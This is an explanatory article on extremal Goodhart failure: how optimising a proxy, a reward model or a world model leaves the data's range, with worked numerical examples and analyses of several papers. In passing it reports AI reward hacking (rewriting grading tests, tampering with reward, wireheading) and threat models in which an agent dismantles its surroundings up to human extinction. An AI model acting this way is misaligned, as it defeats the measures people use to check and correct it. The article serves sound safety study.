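# Extremal Goodhart failure in optimisers that act on an imperfect representation of the world

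## What is extremal Goodhart failure?

Extremal Goodhart failure occurs when a person or machine wants more of something that is hard to measure, maximises a measurable stand-in for it, and ends up in conditions where the stand-in no longer tracks what they wanted. For example, among ordinary people, taller basketball players tend to be better, so a scout who knows nothing else about the candidates does well to prefer the tall ones. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A scout searching the world for height alone would have picked him, even though the link between height and skill seen in ordinary people did not extend to him.

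An *optimiser* is anything that searches a set of options and picks the one with the highest score, such as a company hiring staff, a program planning a route or a training procedure that adjusts an AI system. *True value* is what the designer or user wants more of, even if nobody can measure it. The *proxy* is the measurable or learned stand-in that the optimiser maximises. Some optimisers also need a *world model*, a learned function that predicts what state follows an action, so that they can score that state. The optimiser's *representation* of the world consists of its proxy, its world model or both. The *feasible set* contains everything the optimiser could bring about, and the *observed region* is the part of that set that supplied the data used to build the representation. Extremal Goodhart failure occurs when the highest-scoring option lies outside the observed region and the representation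 is wrong there.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The name comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to control inflation by steering the quantity of money, and each tended to target the measure of money that had until then had the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. According to a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdown looked worst for the very measures the banks had targeted. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, examined Britain's unhappy experience with the system of monetary control it introduced in 1971. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the original paper after a conference in Sydney, credits the paper with the first reference to the law, which holds that a regularity found in past data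 "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart meant this as a throwaway line, based on some limited observation and no deeper theory. Most people now know the law from a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Researchers still use the scheme. For example, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) presents it alongside newer formal definitions.

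Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four and the only unavoidable one. Suppose that the proxy equals true value plus random noise. An option with a very high score then probably has both a high true value and a lucky error, so the optimiser should expect less true value than the score indicates. The scout who drafts on height alone will get a team that plays worse than the general trend suggested, but still better than a short team would have. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when true value and noise are independent and normally distributed, expected true value always rises with the proxy, only more slowly.

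For this reason a forum critique, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that the regressional variant is not an instance of Goodhart's law, since the measure was imperfect before anyone optimised it and gets no worse at the upper end. The objection is partly about words, but it identifies a real difference. A user whose prediction was too high will be somewhat disappointed but may still have chosen the best option available, whereas a reversal in the relation between the measure and the goal can make the choice itself disastrous.

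In causal Goodhart, raising the proxy breaks its link with true value, as when someone carries an umbrella to try to make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the perhaps legendary story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

### The two forms of the extremal variant

Extremal Goodhart failure occurs when selecting for a high proxy value moves the system into a region where the relation between the proxy and the true value no longer holds. It requires neither an opponent nor a mistake about cause and effect. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways it can happen.

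They call the first *model insufficiency*. A modeller simplifies the relation, either because there were too few observations to reveal its full shape or because a simple rule was more convenient, and the simplification is nearly right in the observed region. In their machine learning example, a curve's higher-order terms (squares, cubes and so on) are tiny over the range of the data, so a modeller who sees no sign of them fits a low-degree polynomial. The optimiser then moves towards inputs where the neglected terms matter, and the polynomial no longer fits. The same underlying law holds everywhere, so a better estimator could in principle have captured it, although a narrow range of data makes its exact shape hard to detect.

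In the second form, *change in regime*, the relation itself differs between regions, so someone who learns it perfectly in the observed region may still be wrong elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples involving wind. In one, the measurement changes. An instrument may read too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, which alters the relation between measured speed and damage. The other example involves a change in the physical relation between wind speed and height, which is different inside the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest layer of the air, than above it.

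### A worked example

Suppose an optimiser controls a quantity x, such as the amount of fertiliser on a field, and the true value is x − 0.1x². Each unit adds less value than the one before. The best amount is 5, which gives a value of 2.5, and beyond 10 the field does worse than with no fertiliser.

The optimiser does not have this formula. It has data for amounts spread evenly from 0 to 1, and its representation is the least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest average squared error on those data. That line is about 0.9x + 0.017. Between 0 and 1 it errs by at most 0.017, which most people would call an excellent fit.

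The line slopes upwards everywhere, so the highest score always belongs to the largest x available. If x may range from 0 to 20, the optimiser picks 20, predicts a value of 18 and gets −20. How bad the result is depends on how far the feasible set extends past the data:

| Largest x available, which the optimiser picks | Predicted value | True value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
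| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 4.52 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 9.02 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 18.02 | −20 | 2.50 |

Up to a limit of 5, the prediction is increasingly too high, but the optimiser still picks the best option every time and true value keeps growing. Past 5, the score keeps rising while true value falls. *Overoptimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where true value starts to fall. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a related distinction between a weak regime, in which more optimisation becomes useless, and a strong one, in which it does harm. Noise alone also produces a gap between prediction and result, so such a gap is weak evidence about which mechanism is at work. A fall in true value under further optimisation is stronger evidence because it rules out the simple regressional case with normal noise, though some other distributions of error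 can also produce a fall.

The example becomes a change in regime if true value is exactly 0.9x up to and including x = 10, and 0.9x − 30 beyond that. An optimiser that has learned the rule 0.9x exactly picks 20, predicts 18 and gets −12, when picking 10 would have given it 9. In the original example, fitting a curve with a squared term to precise data between 0 and 1 would have recovered the true formula, but here no amount of data from that range would help, whatever curve is fitted, because nothing between 0 and 1 depends on what happens above 10.

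### Why the extremal variant is hard to anticipate

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider the extremal variant especially worrying because the proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation. Once optimisation is strong enough, the system can enter a very different domain with little or no warning. They relate the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation (estimating values inside the range of the data) and extrapolation (estimating values outside it).

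For regressional error, Demski and Garrabrant recommend a Bayesian estimate, which allows for the noise and pulls each prediction towards typical values. This removes the predictable disappointment if the statistician's assumptions about the noise are sound. The same remedy exists in principle for extremal error, but it needs a prior (the probabilities that the system starts from) that already allows for the ways the relation might break far from the data. They doubt that any prior can be relied on to account for the flaws in proposals that a search has optimised to score well under that same prior, and they think human judgement would do no better in the same position.

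The fertiliser example supports their claim about the lack of warning, but gives less support to their claim that the change is sharp, because its true curve bends smoothly. Within the range of the data, the straight line is 0.017 too high at both ends and 0.008 too low in the middle. This pattern is the only sign in the data of the curvature that makes 20 a bad choice, and measurement noise of 0.1 would hide it unless there were a great deal of data.

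Manheim is more hopeful in his follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, which classes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid because they already know what to be concerned about. This is fair for the general danger, but knowing that a representation must fail somewhere outside its data is much easier than knowing where. Someone who has only the fitted line cannot tell from it that they should stop at 5.

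### Reward models, policies and distance

In AI research the proxy is often a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate an output or outcome. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and a language model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The optimiser then adjusts a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the policy gives the probability of each possible answer to a prompt. The *base policy* is the policy before optimisation.

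*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how extremal failure arises when a policy is trained against a reward model. Early in training, high reward goes together with real quality, but strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's own training data. The score for these outputs comes to depend on superficial features that used to accompany quality, such as length. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer than one that does not, so a policy can get a high reward by writing long answers that don't explain their reasoning.

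Researchers use the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) to measure how far optimisation has moved a policy. For each possible answer, they take the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the new probability. The result is measured in nats. If the base policy gives two answers an even chance and the optimised policy gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. A policy that always gives an answer which the base policy gave one time in a thousand has moved 6.9 nats. The divergence does not show whether the change was an improvement. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can move a long way without any effect on its reward, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

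A planner can also fail because of errors in its world model. For example, a robot may have learned how its arm responds by observing only slow movements. If it then searches for the fastest way to move a cup, it may choose a violent swing that its model wrongly predicts will succeed. The cup would then break even if the robot's proxy matched the user's wishes perfectly.

*Reward hacking* is a wider term than extremal Goodhart. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and sorts cases into two overlapping groups. In one, the reward itself is flawed. In the other, the reward may be reasonable, but the system uses a glitch or omission in its environment to bypass the task. Such a glitch need not lie in an extreme region. Wang and colleagues also count cases in which a system rewrites the tests that grade its work or tampers with the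 reward directly. These systems change the measurement, whereas the fertiliser optimiser left its proxy alone and maximised it in a place where it was wrong.

The boundary between extremal and causal Goodhart failure is not always clear. Demski and Garrabrant discuss *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. They note that it could be called extremal, because typical actions involve no tampering but the highest-scoring ones tend to. They add that it could equally be called causal, because the intervention breaks the link between the signal and the desired behaviour. They leave open whether wireheading belongs to either variant or is a separate kind of failure.

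## Why does maximising push a system to the edge of what is possible?

The optimiser in the fertiliser example chose the largest amount available because its fitted line rises without end. Something similar happens with any number of quantities, even when the representation is exactly right. An extreme choice is therefore a failure only when the representation points to the wrong extreme or when true value peaks between the extremes.

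### Corners and budgets

Suppose a factory makes x tonnes of one product and y tonnes of another, and its machines can handle at most 1 tonne in total. The feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A triangle is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners, which can have any number of dimensions.

If each product earns a fixed profit per tonne, the total profit is a *linear* function of x and y, and it is at least as high at some corner of the triangle as at any other point. Every point in the triangle, as in any polytope, is a weighted average of the corners, and because profit is linear, the profit at that point is the same weighted average of the profits at the corners. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no point has a higher profit than the best corner. A point that isn't a corner can match the best corner only when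 two or more corners tie for the highest profit.

The argument also covers *convex* objectives, which curve upwards, as when each extra tonne earns more than the last. A convex objective's score at an average of several points is no higher than the average of their scores, so no mix of corners can score higher than the best corner. If the feasible set has curved sides, the argument uses *extreme points* instead of corners. These are the points that do not lie between two other points of the set. On a disc, they are all the points on the rim.

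Objectives with diminishing returns can favour a mixture. If the profit is √x + √y, where x and y are the tonnes made of each product, the best plan is half a tonne of each, which earns 1.41, while a tonne of either product alone earns 1. But this plan still uses the full tonne of capacity. When making more of some product always raises the score, any plan with spare capacity can be improved, so the optimiser ends up on the boundary of the feasible set. If the objective is also linear, it ends up at a corner.

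A maximiser stops short of the edge when its objective has a peak inside the feasible set. A thermostat that scores a room by how close it is to 20 degrees stops at 20, even if the boiler could heat the room to 35. An optimiser given the true formula for the fertiliser, x − 0.1x², would stop at 5 units even with 20 available. Simple proxies tend to lack such a peak. People usually adopt a measure because more of it was better in the cases they had seen, and those cases rarely show the point at which more stops being better.

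The same geometry applies to choices spread over time. Suppose a car must cover 100 metres as quickly as possible, starting and finishing at rest, and can change its speed by at most 4 metres per second each second. The fastest drive is full throttle for 5 seconds, which brings the car to 20 metres per second at the halfway mark, and then full braking for another 5. Engineers call this *bang-bang control*, or on-off control. It arises when the effect of the control at each moment is proportional to its setting, because the best setting is then at one end of the range. The objective "arrive as soon as possible" leaves out a passenger's dislike of being thrown about.

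### Policies as points in a polytope

An AI agent that acts over many steps chooses a policy, and policies have the same geometry when described by their *visit counts*. These record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a visit now counts as 1, a visit one step later as 0.9, the next as 0.81, and all the steps together add up to 10. In a world with one state and two actions, always taking the first action gives counts of (10, 0), and always taking the second gives (0, 10). Choosing by a fair coin toss at each step gives expected counts of (5, 5), halfway along the line between them.

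In a larger world, the counts must obey one linear equation per state, which sets the visits to that state equal to the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states. These equations, together with the rule that no count can be negative, define a polytope. A corner of the polytope has at most as many positive counts as there are states that the policy reaches. Each of those states needs at least one positive count, so each has exactly one. A policy at a corner is therefore *deterministic*, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that the long-run share of time a policy spends in each state, without discounting, also forms a polytope.

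A policy's expected total reward is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count, so it is linear in the counts. A linear function over the set of possible counts always has a maximum at one of the set's corners, which correspond to deterministic policies, so some deterministic policy is always among the best. If the designer changes the reward slightly, the best policy either stays the same or jumps to another corner, where the agent may act differently in every state.

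This helps to explain why optimisation leaves the observed region. Training data usually come from many people, or from a base policy that varies its behaviour, so the visit counts in the data lie inside the polytope, while the optimum lies at a corner. The geometry gives the direction of the push but not how far it goes. Training that ends early or penalises departures from the base policy may stop well short of the corner.

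### How a small error can switch corners

Suppose the factory's true profit is x + 0.99y. The best plan is to make only the first product, for a profit of 1. An accountant who overestimates the second product's profit by about 2 per cent will maximise x + 1.01y instead and make only the second product. This small error moves the plan from one corner to another, but reduces the true profit by only 1 per cent, to 0.99.

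If a proxy is never wrong by more than some amount e for any feasible option, the option that maximises it is at most 2e worse than the best one. The loss reaches 2e when the proxy underrates the best option by e and overrates the chosen one by e. A large move is therefore weak evidence of a large loss. A severe loss requires the proxy to be badly wrong about an option the optimiser can reach.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy obtain the worst possible result from a small error in the reward, which seems at first to contradict this. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a *common state* with a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε at each step of reaching an *instrumental goal*, which is useful only as a means and has a reward of −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the *terminal goal*, which the designer wants for its own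 sake. The terminal goal has a large reward M, but the agent then goes straight back to the common state.

With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, the values in their diagrams, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. Its average reward is (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12, which is the best possible. An agent that reaches the instrumental goal and stays there gets the worst possible average, −1.

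Now suppose that the proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1.3, because it leads to something good. An agent that stays there forever scores 1.3 per step on the proxy, while one that keeps moving scores (1.3 + 20)/17, or about 1.25. The agent that maximises the proxy stays, and its true average reward is −1. With any reward below 1.25 for the instrumental goal, it would have kept moving and achieved the best possible result. (The paper's own illustration sets this reward at M/20. That is enough to cause the failure only if ε is below 1/19, so it would not work with the values in the diagrams.)

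The error here is 2.3, the difference between −1 and 1.3. The agent can collect the reward of 20 for the terminal goal only about once in 17 steps, so the true averages of all policies lie between −1 and 1.12. The error is larger than that whole range, and the general limit on losses still holds. It raises the score of the policy that passes through the instrumental goal by only 0.14 per step, but raises the score of the policy that stays there by the full 2.3, so someone who watched only agents that kept moving would have little reason to suspect a problem.

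Marklund and colleagues study a source of error they call conflation. People often like a situation because of what they expect to follow from it, so a reward inferred from their choices can mix the true reward of a state with its *value*, meaning how much more reward than average an agent can expect from that state onwards. The share of value in this mixture is β. They prove that for any β above zero, however small, the agent that maximises the proxy gets −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough.

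The environment in this theorem depends on β. For β = 0.1, the proof uses an M above 900 and an ε below 1/30. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a β of about 0.13 is enough to cause the failure. The theorem shows that any amount of conflation, however small, is unsafe in some environment, but not that slight conflation is dangerous in a given one.

Severe conflation is easier to produce. The usual way of learning a reward from comparisons assumes that people judge a short clip of behaviour by the reward collected within it. If people also consider where the clip ends, and each clip shows a single step, the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, the agent then gets −1 for any M above about 1.08.

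Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as a real case. The player must use a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards. They expect similar problems wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and an agent can linger in promising but unrewarding ones.

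### What happens to the things the proxy leaves out

In the three-state example, the proxy covers every state but gets one of them wrong. A proxy can also leave out things that matter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in an online discussion that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he added, the solution may be highly undesirable. Neth quotes this remark in *Against Proxy Optimization* as the intuition behind a formal model of the problem.

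Maximising an objective often pushes other variables to extremes, but not always. A variable unconnected to the objective could end up anywhere, because the optimiser gains nothing by moving it. The push towards an extreme comes from competition for resources. For example, a thermostat that scores only the temperature will use as much gas as it takes to reach 20 degrees, because burning gas raises the temperature.

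*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) builds this competition into the model that Neth discusses. The model describes the state of the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each. A budget limits how much of everything the world can contain, and each attribute has a lower bound. A robot gradually changes the world to raise a proxy, which increases with each attribute it covers but leaves out at least one.

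Their Theorem 1 shows that if a robot settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose one of these attributes were still above its bound. The robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then raise the proxy by spending the freed budget on an attribute that the proxy does cover. The state would therefore not have the highest possible proxy score, and the robot would not have settled there.

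The proof doesn't depend on how the robot searches or how important the missing attributes are, but it applies only to a proxy that always increases. If the proxy had an attainable target, such as a fixed amount of revenue, the robot would have no reason to strip resources from everything else once it reached that target.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. The proxy covers only ad revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is harder. If no attribute can fall below 0, true value is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, it is highest when each of them is 7.07 and the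 other two attributes are 0, which gives a true value of 14.1.

Suppose that the system starts with 4 of each. The model allows many routes to the final state. On the route below, the robot first uses the spare budget and only then begins to cut diversity and well-being:

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
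| 5.83 | 4 | 11.66 | 19.66 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises true value, almost to its maximum. After that, each further gain in the proxy reduces true value by more than the one before. In the last step of the table, the proxy rises by 0.14 and true value falls by 1.86. A designer who saw only the proxy would see steady progress, with smaller gains towards the end.

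The robot finishes in the same place wherever it starts. If it starts with 4 of each, the total value to the designer falls from 16 to 14.1. If it starts with 3 of each, the total rises from 12 to 14.1, but it could have reached 18.8 if the robot had left diversity and well-being at 3 and spent only the spare budget.

### When the final state is worse than the start

Proxy optimisation may still end in a state that is optimal by the true measure, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, so Theorem 1 does not show that it does harm. In Neth's example, x + y can be at most 5, neither x nor y can be negative, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The optimiser cuts x to 0 and raises y to 5. This state also has the highest true value, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the limit on x + y.

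Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identifies when harm is guaranteed. Its condition concerns the set of states that are within the budget and reach at least a given level of true value, ignoring the lower bounds on attributes. This set must be *compact* for every level, however low, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction either breaks the budget or drops true value below that level. The condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy, optimisation can drive true value as low as one likes if the lower bound of a missing attribute is low enough.

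The proof of the harmful direction resembles that of Theorem 1. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among those that reach the chosen level of value. If the lower bound allows it, the robot can exceed that score by lowering a missing attribute a little further and using the freed resources to raise the proxy. The new state must fall below the chosen level, since otherwise the old one would not have had the highest score. So as the robot approaches the maximum proxy score, it ends up in states below the chosen level of value.

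The loss from maximising one attribute can depend heavily on how far the ignored attribute can fall. Suppose two attributes, x and y, can sum to at most 2, and true value is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y). The benefit from each attribute levels off as it grows, and the harm increases without limit as it falls. The best state is x = y = 1, worth 1.26. An optimiser that maximises x alone pushes y down to its lower bound. If that bound is 0, the result is worth 0.86, a modest loss. If the bound is −1, the result is worth −0.77, and if it is −5, about −146.

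Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their content example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but it does not quite fit their assumptions. They assume that raising any attribute uses more of the budget, and a sum of squares increases with an attribute only while that attribute is positive. Pushing diversity below 0 would use up budget instead of freeing it, so the robot would stop at 0 even if the lower bound were far lower. Harm in this example depends on whether the starting state was worth more than 14.1, and the loss can't grow without limit.

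Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. It is too weak because it implies harm only if a lower bound is low enough, and real lower bounds may not be. In his example, true value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can be negative, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a value of 6.64. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness gives about 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with a value of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only one is a loss.

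The condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a minimum. With such a measure, every state within the budget has at least the minimum value, including states in which some attribute has fallen without limit, so the set is not compact. Neth replaces x + y in his example with an S-shaped function of x + y that lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks the states in the same order, so the proxy leads to the same inferior result, but compactness no longer holds. He concludes that a limit on how bad things can get does not prevent a proxy from failing.

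Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state with the highest true value has at least one missing feature above its minimum. By Theorem 1, every missing feature is at its minimum in the proxy's final state, so that state can't have the highest true value. But it may still be better than the starting state, as it is for someone who begins at (2, 2).

*Actual Balance* holds if some missing feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy drives the feature to its minimum, so it ends in a loss. In the example with happiness and beauty, no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. The condition therefore holds for someone who starts at (3, 3) but not for someone who starts at (2, 2), and only the first person ends up worse off.

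Both conditions also assume less about true value, because neither requires a measure of how much better one state is than another. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank.

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the content example, suppose well-being falls to 0 while the other three attributes share the budget equally. Each can then reach 5.77, for a total of 17.3. If the system starts with 4.5 of each attribute, its total is 18, which is above 17.3, so the condition holds. If it starts with 4 of each, its total is only 16 and the condition fails, but optimising the proxy still makes things worse because it drives diversity to 0 as well.

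The condition is also demanding because it covers every feasible state, including those with huge gains in everything the proxy measures. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and gives the example of a university department that judges itself by its number of publications. No number of papers would make up for research with no significance. This defence is convincing for features that are essential to the whole, such as significance in research or safety in a drug, but less so where one good can substitute for another or where the lowest possible level of a feature is still tolerable.

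Neth notes that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins without further assumptions about the route the system takes. Someone who can detect when true value starts to fall could stop the optimisation in time, much as Karwowski and colleagues propose for reinforcement learning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under strong assumptions, a designer can avoid the loss by repeatedly changing the proxy.

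### How much information a safe proxy would need

The models so far assume a world with a handful of attributes and a budget. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) drop both assumptions and ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to keep it from doing serious harm. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy objective of this kind in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

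The paper defines catastrophe by comparing an agent's performance with two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. It will do little good, but it also lacks the skill to do much harm, and the paper compares it to an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal, which could do much worse because it would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. The analysis therefore assumes that skilled pursuit of a random goal is worse than incompetence, which is plausible, but the paper does not prove it.

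Their main theorem sets a lower bound on how much information about true value a proxy must contain to keep performance above the threshold. The bound is the product of 1/p and a KL divergence that grows as the threshold rises above the lower baseline. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. The smaller p is, the more outcomes the proxy must judge correctly, because the designer can't tell in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach.

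True value in the model lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the lower baseline, with the theorem's allowance for variation, is 0.01. The divergence is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 billion bits of information about true value, or about 290 megabytes. That would be a lot of human feedback, but it is not obviously unattainable.

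Marklund and colleagues arrive at a far larger amount. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own interpretation, the divergence reflects the information needed to find some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. The divergence would reach a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. A stronger argument for a prohibitive amount would be that p could be far below one in a billion if each outcome is a detailed history of events.

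That argument is limited by the theorem's most restrictive assumption, which is that the true values of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, knowing that one outcome is good tells you nothing about another, even if the two differ only in a trivial detail. Real preferences don't work this way, and reward models are useful because they generalise from one case to similar ones. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes but none between groups, with p now the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes are often attainable or unattainable together. It is still unknown how far generalisation would reduce the requirement in practice.

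The theorem also assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what follows from true value, but real designers know a lot about what their systems could bring about. It does not cover proxies that designers revise during use. It also does not settle what happens when developers train a system and then freeze it, since the frozen system may not be maximising anything in use. Another theorem shows that if an agent is sufficiently constrained, some proxy with very little information can still improve on the harmless baseline.

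### What "pursued to the extreme" leaves open

The results on missing attributes describe what happens when an optimiser pursues its goal to the extreme. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) propose a hypothesis about this limit, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Its *weak version* is that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. This version concerns only the limit of optimisation. A *quantitative version* would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause an undesirable outcome, and how that amount depends on the goal.

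In the fertiliser example, the weak claim is that maximising the fitted line will ruin the field if enough fertiliser is available, and the quantitative claim adds that true value falls beyond 5 units and drops below zero beyond 10. Someone with only 4 units can accept the weak claim and still use all of them. Similarly, a person could accept the weak version of the hypothesis and still expect no extinction, because the dangerous amount of optimisation might be more than any real system will ever apply.

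Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether even the weak version is true, but they set out a representative argument for it. People can't specify their values perfectly, and an agent with a flawed goal has reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources. Humans need those surroundings to survive, and a powerful enough agent could get around any restrictions placed on it. They then ask what a formal model would need to test this argument. For example, the model must not treat the things people care about as basic ingredients, because much of the difficulty lies in describing them. The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost any part of its environment, and some outcomes must represent extinction.

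By this standard, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can't test the argument, because community well-being is one of its basic variables and the robot adjusts it directly. The model can still explain why an optimiser depletes whatever its proxy leaves out. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model rich enough to meet all their conditions would be extremely hard to analyse, and that current scientific methods might therefore be unable to detect the danger even if it is real.

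## Why are errors amplified where the optimiser ends up?

Extremal Goodhart failure depends on leaving the observed region, not on reaching the edge of the feasible set, and the two boundaries may be far apart. A factory that has often run at full capacity has data from the edge of its feasible set, so a manager who chooses full capacity again can rely on past experience.

Conversely, an option can be outside the observed region but well inside the feasible set. This can happen with an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Each pixel's brightness can take any value from 0 to 1, so the set of all possible pictures is a cube with one dimension per pixel. At the cube's corners, every pixel is pure black or pure white. Starting from a photograph of a cat, a search can often find tiny changes to the pixels that make the classifier confident that the picture shows a bus, although people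 still see a cat. Most pixels in this *adversarial input* have intermediate brightness, so the picture is far from any corner. But a real photograph would almost never contain that precise pattern of changes, so the classifier's training data included nothing like it.

### What a limit on the error guarantees

If a proxy errs by at most e for every feasible option, maximising it can lose at most 2e of true value. Let U be the proxy, V the true value, a the option with the highest proxy score and b the option with the highest true value. Then V(a) is at least U(a) − e. Since a has the highest score, U(a) is at least U(b), which is at least V(b) − e. So V(a) is at least V(b) − 2e.

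The loss depends on the proxy's errors at only two options, the one the optimiser chooses (a) and the one that is truly best (b). Define the error as the proxy score minus the true value. The loss is then the error at a, minus the error at b, minus the amount by which a's proxy score exceeds b's. An error that is the same for every option cancels out. In the fertiliser example with 20 units available, the fitted line is 38 too high at 20 units and 2 too high at 5, and it scores 20 units 13.5 higher than 5, so the loss is 38 − 2 − 13.5 = 22.5.

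The guarantee needs a limit that holds throughout the feasible set. The fitted line's limit of 0.017 holds only for amounts from 0 to 1, so it guarantees a loss of at most 0.034 over that range and nothing beyond it.

A low average error guarantees little about the option the optimiser picks. Suppose a proxy correctly scores a million options with true values between 0 and 1, but gives a score of 2 to one additional option worth −100. The optimiser will always pick that option because it has the highest score. Yet the proxy's average error is only about 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 random options would miss the bad one 999 times in 1,000.

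A bound in *Best-of-Tails*, by Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), shows how much protection a low average error gives. One of its terms is the typical error on the base policy (the square root of the average squared error) multiplied by √(1 + χ²). The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities, minus 1. If the base policy picks at random in the example with a million options, the typical error is about 0.102, and a policy that always picks the bad option has a multiplier of 1,000. Their product is about 102, which equals the proxy's error on that option.

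The multiplier is smaller, roughly √(n/2), for *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. For 1,000 answers it is about 22. Even so, as n grows, the search soon depends on a small part of the reward model's range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that a fault affecting only the top 1 per cent of scores will barely change an average over all answers. With 64 answers, though, the winner comes from that top 1 per cent almost half the time.

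### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler describe the bias behind regressional Goodhart. The option with the highest estimate has probably been overestimated, even if every estimate is right on average. If all options have the same true value and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the highest estimate averages about 1.5 among 10 options, 3.2 among 1,000 and 4.9 among a million.

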